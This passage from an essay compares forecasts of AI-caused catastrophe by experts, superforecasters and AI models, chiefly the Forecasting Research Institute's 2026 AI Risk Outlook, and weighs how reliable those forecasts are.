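| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

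If people who are good at predicting others also tend to be good at predicting the future, these lower numbers deserve more weight. There is some evidence of this over short periods, but none over many decades.

Familiarity could also explain the pattern. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may know how their colleagues think.

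That doesn't explain why the best-scoring experts were less worried than other experts. One possible reason is that people tend to assume others share their views. If a group's median is 2%, someone who believes 20% and expects others to agree overestimates the median by 18 percentage points, while someone who believes 0.1% underestimates it by only 1.9. Depending on how the scoring treats these errors, it could penalize worried people more than unworried ones, even if the worried people are right about AI.

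Relying on the high scorers has an unclear effect on AI's share, because they gave lower estimates for catastrophic risks in general. The five best-scoring experts put the AI risk at a quarter of the whole group's figure. If they put the non-AI risk at 8%, as the XPT experts did, AI's share would be 27%. If they also put the non-AI risk at a quarter of the group's figure, AI's share would still be 60%.

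### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began to collect weekly forecasts from AI models for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. The institute chose the four models with the highest eligible scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and allowed only one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The published forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts.

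These are the forecasts from September 10, 2026, with AI's implied share in the last column.

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The share for the next 12 months is very rough, because rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 11% to 43%. The later figures imply an AI risk of about 0.28% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.13% a year after that, while the risk from other causes stays near 0.09% a year. In the models' forecasts, then, AI is apparently most dangerous before 2050. These forecasts are higher than those of LEAP's experts for both the risk from AI and AI's share, which the experts put at about half for both 2050 and 2100.

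The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If both put the non-AI risk at 2.5%, AI's share of the total risk would be 38% for Opus 5 and 75% for GPT-6 Astra. Harford's column, published six weeks after the launch, gives the AI risk by 2050 as less than 5%, with the total still at 8.5%, so the implied share had fallen from 71% to below 59%. With only four models, a revised forecast from one of the middle two can be enough to cause a drop of this size, so it may not reflect any real change in the danger.

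The institute also asks how the risks depend on AI progress. Each model forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 on the assumption that the March 2027 score on the capabilities index would be fairly high by that model's own estimate. This assumption typically raised the forecast by a factor of 1.42, which would increase the 0.47% to 0.67%. If the non-AI risk stayed the same, AI's share by 2030 would rise from 43% to 51%.

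These forecasts are worth taking seriously mainly because AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the models on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about real events. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

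Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. This is the main complaint in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it works with superforecasters, but the institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges the same weakness. A more direct contest supports the claim of near-equality. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

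Most of the best forecasting systems are specialized, while AIRO uses general models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind. The type of question is a greater concern. About a year earlier, the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A direct question about AI's share would be conditional. AIRO avoids this problem by asking for the AI risk and the total risk separately, but dividing the first by the second gives a sensible share only if the two answers are consistent.

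AI forecasters, like human ones, also keep underestimating AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in one well-known 2021 forecast of AI's future mostly held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Errors about politics matter here because the share depends heavily on whether governments control AI and whether they avoid a nuclear war.

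Agreement among models wouldn't be strong evidence either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no deadline. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers asked the same question. Kauk doesn't interpret the models' agreement as knowledge. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. AIRO's models can find published forecasts on the web, so they may do the same, though their estimate of AI risk for 2100 is more than twice that of LEAP's experts.

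As with the superforecasters, the only test of these models is their short-term accuracy. A system can join ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it enters, while AIRO's last deadline is 74 years away. AIRO also includes forecasts of smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks and epidemics, and Harford thinks we might learn something from these about the larger ones. They will at least show whether the models can predict how often AI causes serious harm, though not whether they can predict how often such harm would go on to kill a tenth of humanity.
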